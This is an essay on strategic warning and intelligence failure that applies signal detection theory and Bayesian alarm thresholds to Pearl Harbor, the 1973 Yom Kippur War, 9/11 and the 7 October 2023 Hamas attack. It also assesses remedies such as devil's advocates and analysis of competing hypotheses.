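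### Deriving the alarm rule

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies a warning. A warning before an attack is a hit, and silence before an attack is a miss. A warning when no attack comes is a false alarm. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the best policy by comparing the expected value of each choice.

Let q be the probability of an attack after all the evidence. A warning turns out to be a mistake only if no attack comes, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Silence turns out to be a mistake only if an attack does come, so its expected cost is q × the cost of a miss. Warning is therefore the better choice when

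q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left-hand side is the odds after the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these equal the likelihood ratio times the starting odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Moving the starting odds to the other side gives the rule for raising an alarm:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The rarer the attack, the stronger the evidence has to be. The worse a miss would be, the weaker it can be.

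The harm from a miss or a false alarm is the difference between the outcome with a warning and the outcome without one. For a miss, this may be much less than the total damage from the attack. If a commander could do nothing useful with a warning, a miss does no harm in this sense, and no evidence is strong enough to justify risking a false alarm.

Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1 percent per period and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. Officials should then act on a warning if it is at least 99 × 1/50, or about 2, times as likely before an attack as in a quiet period. A warning system that goes off before 80 percent of attacks and in 5 percent of quiet periods has a ratio of 80/5, or 16, which is well above 2, so officials should act when it goes off.

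Suppose a warning system catches 80% of attacks and goes off in 5% of quiet periods. If attacks come in 1% of periods, most of its alarms will still be false. In 10,000 periods there will be about 100 attacks and 9,900 quiet periods. The system will catch 80 attacks, miss 20 and raise 495 false alarms, so about six in seven of its 575 alarms will be false. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50, the system's errors will do 1,495 units of harm. Never warning would do 5,000, and warning in every period would do 9,900.

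McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, gives a similar example with a much better detector, a workplace drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. If 2 percent of the staff use drugs, only 28 percent of the people who test positive are users. McClelland hopes this arithmetic will help officials accept that false alarms about rare events are inevitable. But if repeated false alarms lead officials to ignore warnings, each one does harm beyond the expense of the precautions it sets off, and the threshold for raising the alarm should be higher.

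### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Evidence varies in strength, so someone has to choose how strong it must be to set off an alarm. The standard theory represents this with two overlapping bell curves, one for the strength of the evidence in quiet periods and another, further to the right, for its strength before an attack. The warning threshold is a vertical line through both. Moving the line left catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

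The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of quiet periods with an alarm, for each position of the line. A detector that raises alarms at random produces a diagonal. The further apart the bell curves are, the more the ROC curve bulges towards the corner where the system catches every attack and raises no false alarms. The usual measure of this separation is d′, the distance between the centres of the bell curves in standard deviations, which is about 2.5 for the system in the example above.

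The table covers the same 10,000 periods, with 100 attacks. It shows that system at three thresholds, and then a better detector.

| | Attacks caught | Quiet periods with an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 56% | 1% | 44 | 99 | 2,299 |
| Original threshold | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 | 1,495 |
| Loose threshold | 95% | 20% | 5 | 1,980 | 2,230 |
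| Better detector | 90% | 2% | 10 | 198 | 698 |

Moving the threshold for raising an alarm only trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, an intelligence service needs to get better at telling signals from noise, which might take a new source or analysts who know the language.

The original threshold is close to the best one. Its ratio of 16 is an average over all the evidence that sets off the alarm, from marginal to overwhelming. Under the bell-curve assumption, the weakest evidence that sets it off has a ratio of about 2.7. Evidence with a ratio above 2 is worth a warning, so the threshold could be slightly lower.

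A service that has just missed an attack can miss fewer by lowering its threshold for warning, which is easy to mistake for getting better at detecting attacks. In McClelland's example from the Persian Gulf, the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet in May 1987 but did not treat it as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the attack on the *Stark* probably made commanders more willing to shoot. He sees the same pattern in the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which came soon after American intelligence had missed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

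Two pairs of events are too few to establish this, and he presents it as reasonable speculation. Experiments do show that people move their thresholds when costs or base rates change. Landy reports that they usually move them in the right direction but not far enough, and that they do especially badly when what they are looking for is very rare.

Finding out whether an intelligence service has become more accurate or just quicker to warn requires counting its misses and false alarms, along with the many days when nobody warned and nothing happened. McClelland found that American intelligence estimates were hard to score. They included a standard page explaining terms such as "unlikely" and "probably", but the unclassified ones mostly used words like "could", which are compatible with any outcome. Dutch weather forecasters improved markedly in the year after they first saw their scores, though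 they had the advantage of learning the right answer every day.

### Warning now or waiting

The alarm rule covers a single decision, but in a crisis an analyst who stays silent today can still warn tomorrow with more evidence, until too little time is left to respond. Blum and Paté-Cornell modeled this choice between warning now and waiting, and applied their model to the period from 27 November 1941 to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

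Blum and Paté-Cornell's model starts with probabilities for which of six targets the Japanese carriers had orders to attack and whether they had orders to go straight there. It divides the Pacific into triangles that the carriers would need a day to cross, and assigns a probability to every move they could make in each 12-hour period. The new evidence is radio silence. For each location, Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate how likely silence would be if the carriers were there, allowing for the chance that the American listening stations were not working.

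The remaining inputs are costs and lead times. A lead time is the notice that a planned response requires. Blum and Paté-Cornell allow two days for Manila Bay and for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and seven days for Singapore and Borneo, where reinforcements would have further to go. The model counts a warning with less notice than this as a miss. Warning earlier than necessary has no added benefit and brings forward the cost of responding. In each period, the analyst compares the expected cost of warning now with that of warning at every later time. If a later time has a lower expected cost, the analyst waits for the next piece of evidence and recalculates.

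The Philippines was the most likely target throughout. Given the breakdown in negotiations and the reports of Japanese task forces forming, the model put the chance that the carriers were bound for Manila Bay at 85.5 percent and for Oahu at 9.5 percent. Even on 6 December, after ten days of silence, the probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5 percent. Yet under the model, a warning about Oahu was due on 2 December, five days before the attack.

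This result depends mostly on Blum and Paté-Cornell's assumption that an unwarned strike on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert there. Under the simple alarm rule, that ratio would justify a warning once the probability of a strike reached about 1 in 100,000. The model did not call for a warning on 27 November because the carriers needed at least four and a half days to reach Hawaii, so the analyst still had time to wait.

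Blum and Paté-Cornell searched senior officials' papers for any sign of how the officials had weighed the harm of a missed attack against the harm of an alert, and found nothing to base the figures on. They admit that the numbers rest on their own "sense of history" and that the result is particularly sensitive to the harm assigned to a missed attack. Their ratio looks too high, because weeks of alert would have interrupted training and worn out the scarce patrol planes. The model also assumes that the carriers will attack somewhere sooner or later ("No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature"), so it leaves out the chance that the two governments might have reached a settlement.

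Their treatment of radio silence is also questionable. They fault naval intelligence for concluding from the silence that the carriers were in home waters. By their own figures, silence was 80 percent likely both there and in the open ocean, so it could not distinguish between the two. It did count against the carriers being close to a target such as the Philippines, where they made silence only 50 percent likely. The ratio between those likelihoods is 1.6, and the model applies it again for every 12 hours of silence. The model allows for a broken listening station but not for a standing order of silence. A fleet under such an order will be quiet every day, so twenty silent half-days, rather like ten reports from one agent, are not independent evidence.

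Hindsight may have affected the list of targets too. Blum and Paté-Cornell took Japan's possible objectives from an Army report of July 1941 that did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", and one clearly used the word as a euphemism for attacking American forces in the Philippines or Hawaii. Their reading is defensible, but an analyst at the time could easily have left Oahu out. The model would then never have justified a warning about it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Schweitzer's group replaced every zero with a very small number for this reason.

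The argument for considering unlikely targets does not depend on these figures. An official who asked only for the most likely target would have been told "Manila" every day until the attack on Hawaii. If the official had also asked how much damage each attack would do, he or she might have taken seriously a half-percent chance of losing the fleet.

### Base rates and costs

The alarm rule needs a base rate, but attacks by any particular country are too rare to estimate it well. Suppose a state has attacked its neighbour twice in 50 years, or 600 months. With so few events, the rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.04 and 1.2 percent a month. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio required to raise the alarm would be about 50 at the lowest rate and less than 2 at the highest. If the state changed government 30 years ago and has been at peace since, analysts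 may also reasonably disagree about whether to count the earlier wars at all.

Likelihood ratios pose the same difficulty. Schweitzer contrasts political warning with identifying military units from photographs. Photo analysts could check their estimates against known units to see how often ten tanks appear in a motorised rifle battalion, but analysts of political warning have no comparable record of what finance ministers say before wars.

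The method is also hard to test. Zlotnick had foreseen that it would take a great many trials to catch even a few surprises, because the situation next week is usually much the same as today's. The CIA ran its Arab-Israeli exercise from autumn 1974 to June 1976, and no war broke out. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' own hunches did, which is mildly encouraging, but a method that always predicted peace would have done just as well.

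Expert guesses still have some value. In 1937 Frank Klingberg asked 220 people who knew about world affairs to rate the chance of war within ten years between 88 pairs of states. According to Schweitzer, their answers closely matched the sides and the order of entry in the Second World War. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that foreign policy analysts can make subjective probability estimates that are coherent and useful. That is a good reason to write the estimates down, so that other people can challenge them. But ranking pairs of states by their chance of war within ten years is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack next month.

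No amount of evidence about the enemy can settle how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Two officials who agree that the chance of an attack is 5 percent will disagree about whether to warn if one thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is ten times as bad. The first should warn when the chance of an attack reaches about 2 percent, and the second when it reaches about 9 percent. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst knows and adopts the decision-maker's view of how bad each error is. McClelland suspects that analysts respond instead to the blame they expect. Analysts who work on terrorism have learned that a miss is what ruins them, while those who work on weapons of mass destruction learned from Iraq to fear the false alarm.

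Decision-makers rarely say how bad they think a false alarm would be compared with a miss, and may not have thought about it. Copple describes a meeting where American officers all agreed that their war plan should define "unambiguous warning", then argued for more than 90 minutes without settling on a definition. He complains that planners take the phrase to mean certainty. A government that will not act below a probability of 95 percent is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, and few ministers would defend that ratio if they had to write it down.

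## How a fixed idea explains warnings away: Israel in 1973

Bayes' rule helps only analysts who ask how likely each report would be if their theory were wrong. In the autumn of 1973 Israeli military intelligence mostly asked whether it could fit each report to its theory of when Egypt would go to war, and it nearly always could. On 5 October it still called the probability of war low. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. the next day, Saturday 6 October, which was Yom Kippur. Israel had barely begun to call up the reservists who made up most of its army. Israel won the war but lost 2,656 lives, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

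### The conception

Israelis call the theory "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, it had two parts. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and above all to paralyse the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. If both parts were true, an analyst could rule out war on either front by checking what aircraft Egypt had.

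There were good reasons to believe this. After its air losses in 1967, Egypt could expect heavy casualties if its army entered the Sinai desert without air cover. Egyptian leaders also said so in private. From December 1970 Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a close aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat, gave authentic secret documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A former military intelligence researcher, writing for ICGS, recalls that they included records of summit talks with the Soviet Union. They showed that Egypt did not think it could fight until Moscow supplied long-range MiG-23 aircraft and Scud missiles. Sadat then threatened war more than once without attacking, which seemed to confirm the theory.

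In 1972 Sadat dropped the condition. He decided on a limited war, in which his army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a narrow strip on the far bank and rely on anti-aircraft missiles to keep Israeli planes away. He wanted to force a diplomatic settlement over the land Egypt had lost in 1967, and for that he could use the weapons he already had. Israeli intelligence did not notice the change. (Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said that he had passed on information about the new strategy. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it.)

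Analysts kept checking whether Egypt had the aircraft. Copple describes Zeira watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign, which he thought impossible before the winter. But nobody had the job of asking whether Egypt still believed it needed such a campaign. Military intelligence was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all depended on the same estimate.

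### From Hussein's visit to Yom Kippur

King Hussein of Jordan came secretly to Israel on 25 September to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir. The Middle East Institute New Delhi's *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* describes the meeting. It is by Meron Medzini, who ran the government press office at the time. Hussein said that a highly sensitive source in Syria had reported that the Syrian army and air force were on full war alert and poised to attack. When Meir asked whether Syria would attack alone, he said he expected full collaboration with Egypt. He gave no date. Meir telephoned Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, who decided to visit the northern front the next day and strengthen it.

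Senior intelligence officers discounted Hussein's warning. They believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt and that Egypt was not ready. They could also explain the Syrian alert as defensive, because Israeli fighters had shot down about a dozen Syrian jets on 13 September and Syria might well fear another attack. Hussein had given similar warnings that spring, and no war had followed.

The Egyptian and Syrian forces at the fronts kept growing, and the Agranat Commission called their deployment unprecedented in its size and in how the forces faced the fronts. The research department of Israeli military intelligence thought the Syrian deployment was defensive and the Egyptian one was an exercise like those of earlier years. This was sensible based on troop movements alone, but other details deserved more weight. For example, Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast,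 which is more natural before a battle than during a routine exercise. However, Egypt also publicly released 20,000 reservists on 4 October as part of its deception plan, which made an exercise seem more likely.

Some officers outside the research department read the same movements correctly. Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, concluded from changes in the Egyptian navy that it was preparing for war. Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of the army's Northern Command, concluded the same from Syrian reinforcements, although nobody had told him about Hussein's visit. In Southern Command, which faced Egypt, a lieutenant named Binyamin Siman-Tov wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be a cover for an attack. His superior, who accepted the conception, did not send the reports to headquarters.

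On the night of 4 October Israel intercepted news that the Soviet Union was evacuating the families of its advisers from Syria. Zeira later testified that this troubled him because he couldn't clearly explain it. Moscow might have feared an Israeli attack or quarrelled with its Arab allies, but a theory becomes less likely with each separate excuse it needs. If three independent excuses each have one chance in three of being right, all three will be right only one time in 27. Fear of an Israeli attack would have explained both the Syrian deployment and the evacuation, but it fitted badly with the belief that Egypt was merely holding its annual exercise.

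According to the Agranat Commission, confidence in the estimate began to weaken on Friday 5 October, but the official summary remained "low probability", and in one version even "lower than low". Yona Bandman, who headed the Egyptian branch of the research department, acknowledged in that day's report that the deployment along the canal looked offensive. This was the best evidence against the theory, but he used the theory to discount it, judging war unlikely because, as far as he knew, Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed.

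Marwan had sent a vague message late on 4 October asking for an urgent meeting about war. Zamir flew to London and met him shortly before midnight on the 5th. Marwan put the chance of war the next day at 99 percent, according to the transcripts in Middle East Eye's *Israel*. A phone call woke Meir at 3:50 a.m. with the news, and the full telegram said the two armies would attack "in the early evening". Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* credits this message with moving the accepted estimate from "low probability" to near certainty.

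Marwan could overturn the theory partly because Israel's leaders trusted him more than any other source and his documents had helped to create the theory. But his record on dates was poor. He had reported several that passed without an attack, and in mid-September he had said war would come at the end of the year. His last warning came about ten hours before the attack. The army expected the attack at 6 p.m., four hours later than it came, and the regular tank forces on the canal were still out of position.

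### Why people hold on to a theory

In his 1976 book on misperception, Robert Jervis argued that people routinely fit new information into what they already believe, and that they are often right to. Many reports are ambiguous or false, and an analyst who abandoned a well-supported theory over each odd one could never hold a view for long. Jervis thought people go wrong by doing this more than they realise. They count a report as support for their theory when it fits the alternatives equally well. They also explain away awkward reports one at a time, so they never consider how strong the evidence against their theory is as a whole. He warned against assuming that whoever turns out to be right was more open-minded, because some people who predict a war correctly are just as attached to their own theory.

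Heuer, the CIA veteran, drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, who showed people photographs of ordinary things coming slowly into focus. People who started with a very blurred image were less likely to recognise the subject than people who started with a clearer one, even when both were looking at the same picture. Those who started with the blurrier image had formed guesses and had trouble giving them up. Heuer inferred that an analyst who follows a problem from its obscure beginnings may be at a disadvantage against a newcomer. That might help to explain why a lieutenant saw what the research department did not, although recognising a photograph is very different from judging Sadat's intentions.

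People also differ in how strongly they want a definite answer, a desire the psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the need for cognitive closure. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on an early answer and then stick to it. In a 1993 experiment, he and two colleagues had mock jurors discuss a lawsuit, some of them next to a noisy printer, because noise makes thinking tiring and a quick conclusion attractive. The noise made jurors harder to persuade if they had enough information to form an opinion beforehand, and easier to persuade if they had not yet formed one.

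In 2003 Kruglanski and Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist who has long studied the 1973 failure, applied this idea to Zeira and Bandman. They relied on colleagues' recollections that Zeira had little patience for long, open discussions and humiliated officers he thought unprepared, and that Bandman resisted changing even a comma in his drafts. The Agranat Commission, which had both the testimony and the documents, likewise described Zeira as very self-confident and ready to act as final arbiter.

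This portrait of the two men is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. Nobody measured either man's need for closure before the war, and the colleagues who described them knew how the war had turned out. Zeira had been in the job for only a year and had inherited the conception from his predecessors, so his personality cannot explain where it came from. It may explain why so few objections reached the people he advised.

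### A trap, or one man's conduct?

Michael Handel, who wrote about the war in the 1970s, thought such failures came mainly from the structure of the problem, which a different intelligence chief would have faced too. When an attack looks too risky to attempt, the defender prepares less for it, which makes it less risky. If the defender believes a warning and mobilises, that may deter the attack and make the warning look mistaken. The better an intelligence service's record, the less anyone questions its judgments.

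Bar-Joseph puts more weight on what Zeira did. Israel had secret listening devices inside Egypt, which its leaders regarded as insurance against a surprise attack. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that from June 1973 Israel used them only intermittently, for fear that Egypt would find them, and that only Zeira could order them turned on. Before the war, Menachem Digli, the head of the collection department, repeatedly asked him to do so. Zeira refused, according to testimony in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. The devices seem to have been on for a few hours in the final days before the war and to have picked up nothing unusual.

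In *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls this the missing link between the extensive information Israel had and its decision not to mobilise. Leaders who thought the devices were working took the lack of alarming intercepts as evidence of peace. But a switched-off device is silent whether or not an attack is coming, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Zeira told the inquiry that the devices were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Yet he thought war was too unlikely to risk exposing the devices by using them, so he gave up his best means of checking that judgement.

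Whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors is harder to establish. Raz re-examines that question in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* and asks how likely the devices were to have given any warning. In a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Bar-Joseph concedes that Zeira's reasons are "a mystery which is not likely to be fully solved".

Zeira's defenders blame Marwan. The ICGS essay argues that he was a double agent who planted the conception and timed his warning to be useless. Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* finds the arguments for this groundless, and Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* treats the charge as Zeira's attempt to excuse his own service. Even if the charge were true, it would not excuse much, because other reports pointed quite clearly to an attack, as the ICGS essay itself accepts.

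Handel better explains why a whole intelligence service could believe the conception for years, while Bar-Joseph better explains why it survived the first week of October. On either account, the army still bears responsibility. The Agranat Commission judged that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had enough information to recommend partial mobilisation at the start of that week and extensive mobilisation by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

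### What the Agranat Commission found

The Commission blamed the intelligence failure on stubborn adherence to the conception, the resulting misreading of the warnings, and Zeira's promise to the army that he would always give enough notice of an all-out war for an orderly call-up of the reserves. It found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had nevertheless relied on the promise for its defence, and had no detailed plan for its regular forces to stop a surprise attack on both fronts by themselves. An error in the estimate could therefore do far more damage than if the army had expected its intelligence service to be wrong occasionally.

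The Commission recommended removing Zeira, his deputy for research, Arye Shalev, and Elazar. It cleared Dayan of direct responsibility, reasoning that a defence minister did not have to order more precautions than his military advisers had recommended, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the Saturday morning. JTA's *Behind the Headlines* reported that critics thought the Commission was too lenient with the politicians. Meir resigned about a week after the report appeared. The Commission's standard is defensible for ministers who received only one estimate, but it is less convincing for Meir and Dayan because they had heard Hussein's warning on the day he gave it.

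### Do the cures work?

The Commission wanted the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the regional commands to do more analysis of their own, because one organisation had monopolised the national estimate. Israelis were still debating which agencies should warn of war when the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) appeared. But a second agency adds little if it borrows the first one's conclusion, because its agreement is then not independent evidence. American analysts also thought war unlikely in 1973, though they had their own reports, which CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes as "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, complained during the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

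Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, set up a department, which became known as the devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing estimate. *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023) describes a similar attempt by American intelligence after the war. The Israeli department still existed in 2023 and did not prevent that year's surprise, though we can't infer from one failure how many smaller mistakes it caught. Experiments also give some reason to doubt the method. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people who had been told to play the part. Military intelligence had real dissenters in 1973, including the head of its Syrian branch and the commander of its signals intelligence unit. A devil's advocate would have helped only if Zeira had listened to him more than he listened to them.

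Heuer's remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. In October 1973 the table would have shown that the troop build-up fitted both an exercise and an attack, and so could not support the conception. The departure of the Soviet families would have counted against an exercise, unless the analyst accepted one of the excuses and marked the departure as consistent with an exercise.

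ACH also ignores base rates, because it ranks explanations by counting the evidence inconsistent with each. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the method departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent, and three independent pieces of evidence are each twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise. An analyst who marks all three as inconsistent with an exercise will rank an attack first, although its probability by Bayes' rule is only about 7.5 percent.

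In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. All of them judged the probability of four hypotheses from 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others, and their probabilities were further from adding up to 100 percent. Dhami and her colleagues found that 80 percent of the untrained group had drawn up a similar table anyway, while most of the trained group ignored the instruction to rely only on inconsistent evidence. A trial of the version that the British Cabinet Office teaches found no significant reduction in confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The method also did not change how 191 law students judged a suspect's guilt.

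These results are a good reason not to make ACH compulsory, but the participants were solving invented problems they had no stake in. Israel's analysts had defended the conception for years, and no experiment has tested whether an ACH table can weaken a belief defended for that long. Confirmation bias may also be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. When 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets worked through similar problems, only 19 percent relied solely on evidence that supported a hypothesis, and 66 percent weighed the evidence on both sides.

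Mandel and his colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging helps only when the people polled hold different views. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Bar-Joseph's judgement that many people in military intelligence were warning of danger in 1973, whereas most of the directorate shared the same mistaken view in 2023. A poll of its officers on 5 October 1973 would probably have put the probability of war well above "low", and the chief of staff could have seen how much they disagreed.

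## How organisations lose warnings: 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023

In October 1973, Lieutenant Siman-Tov wrote reports that his superior did not pass on. An organisation can lose a warning like this without anyone breaking a rule. The person who sees the evidence may not be allowed to share it, or may be too junior to be believed. Two offices may each assume that the other is dealing with it. Even a warning that reaches the generals can produce no action, because nobody is responsible for ordering a response.

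### Two men in San Diego

In January 2000 the CIA followed an al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. An FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but a CIA officer told him to hold it back, and he never sent it. In March the CIA learned that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. Nobody told the FBI or put either man on a watchlist, and the two settled in San Diego under their own names.

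An FBI analyst working at the CIA pieced this together in late August 2001. FBI headquarters then asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar, but marked the request as routine. An agent there who was investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole* wanted to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him he couldn't, because the lead came from intelligence and he worked on criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the headquarters analyst had misunderstood the rules. On 11 September both men were on the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

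Several people each handled part of this case, but nobody was in charge of all of it. Finding the two men might not have revealed the plot, because the CIA's messages did not mention hijacking. But if the FBI had known about them in early 2000, it would have had a year and a half to watch them, rather than less than three weeks to find them.

Americans often call this a failure to "connect the dots". In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the American non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell (2024) argue that Israel's failure in 2023 was different because junior analysts did piece the evidence together, but their superiors refused to consider their conclusions. This is mostly right, although some of the superiors also lacked information that colleagues already had.

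### Jericho Wall

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza, killed more than 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army had obtained their plan more than a year earlier. The 40-page document, which the army code-named Jericho Wall, called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or a sabbath. Drones would knock out cameras and communications equipment before fighters moved on military bases and kibbutzim (communal villages). According to Hanauer and Connell, the attack followed the plan almost exactly.

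Israeli intelligence had found an earlier, more conceptual version of the plan in 2018, and Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that word of it reached the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that year. Aman, Israel's military intelligence, obtained the detailed version in May 2022. Analysts briefed the heads of Aman and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border. In July the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force on the border, gave senior commanders a presentation called "The Mass Invasion Plan of Hamas" and called such an invasion the gravest threat they faced.

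Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described an army that Hamas hoped to build one day. They had reason to think so, since general staffs write plans for wars they never fight, and a plan is much weaker evidence of a coming attack than an order to carry one out. The plan also went far beyond the worst case that Southern Command had prepared for, which was several dozen fighters crossing at six to eight points.

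But officers who doubted the plan could have used it as a list of indicators, asking analysts to report each time Hamas gained a capability it required. Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone gave such an order. In the year before the war, Hamas got better at firing heavy rocket barrages, flying explosive drones into observation systems and breaching the barrier. An army panel later identified all these changes as signs that the army had not fully dealt with.

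The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 and took no further measures, because no new intelligence had come in. New intelligence had become less likely because in 2021 Aman had cut the number of people following Gaza in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and stopped the unit's coverage of Gaza at night and on weekends. The unit also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. In November 2022 Southern Command circulated a conference summary of about 60 pages. One page mentioned the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid".

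Knowledge of the plan also spread unevenly. Some senior officers who read it in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been working on it for five or six years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says that nobody told him the plan existed until late October, after the war had begun. He had earlier headed Aman, commanded Southern Command and served as deputy chief of staff. His account serves his interests, but if it is true, the army's top commander had not heard of a document that his subordinates had been discussing for more than a year.

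### The people who warned

The border observers were mostly young female conscripts who watched Gaza through cameras and sensors. In 2023 they reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on replicas of a kibbutz, an observation post and an Israeli tank. They also saw people approach the fence with maps, examine the ground and dig holes, at first once or twice a week and by the autumn almost constantly. One observer was told that the people at the fence were farmers. A senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

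A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V. or W., reached the same view from intercepts. In July 2023 she reported that battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim. She later wrote that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper", because Hamas had forces that had practised it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her the scenario was "completely imaginary". She raised it again at the end of September. He thought a raid unlikely and postponed the discussion until after Sukkot. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, the holiday that ends the festival.

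Hanauer and Connell think that Aman's rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women. The threat of a court martial supports them, but rank and sex can't be the whole explanation, because Aman ignored its devil's advocate as well. By 2023 that department had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists. Its head nevertheless wrote to senior officials on 21 and 26 September to say that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He repeated this at a meeting of the intelligence branch and then in a presentation to the head of Aman. He had the right to be heard and he was heard, and it made no difference. (His warning was less specific than V.'s, and Israel and the armed groups in Gaza had fought several short rounds in recent years.)

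Southern Command also set up "red teams" in the weeks before the attack to challenge the assumption that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September they reported that the Hamas leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation. They were due to report again in November.

An informant in Gaza told the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, that Hamas planned an attack for the week after Yom Kippur, which fell on 25 September. His handlers' superiors considered him credible but did not pass the report up, because they expected to receive more intelligence if an attack was close. But the Shin Bet had too few informants to rely on this in Gaza, where recruiting had become much harder after Israel withdrew its settlers in 2005 and Hamas took over in 2007.

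According to testimony to a later panel, only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in Aman insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. As with Grabo's dissenting minorities, nobody has counted the equally confident warnings that proved wrong. But senior officers could have checked the drills, whatever they thought of the person reporting them.

### The night of 6 October

Hamas had organised riots at the border on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was quiet. One duty intelligence officer told investigators there had been nothing to put in the daily report. Some commanders went home, and others brought their children to the base for the holiday.

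That evening and night Aman and Southern Command received five warning signs, according to the army inquiry described in Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give them a more reliable connection inside Israel, and Hamas's rocket units made suspicious movements. Officers found an innocent explanation for each sign. Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards during earlier exercises, and the other signs had precedents too. Hamas might also have been nervous, because leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders in Gaza.

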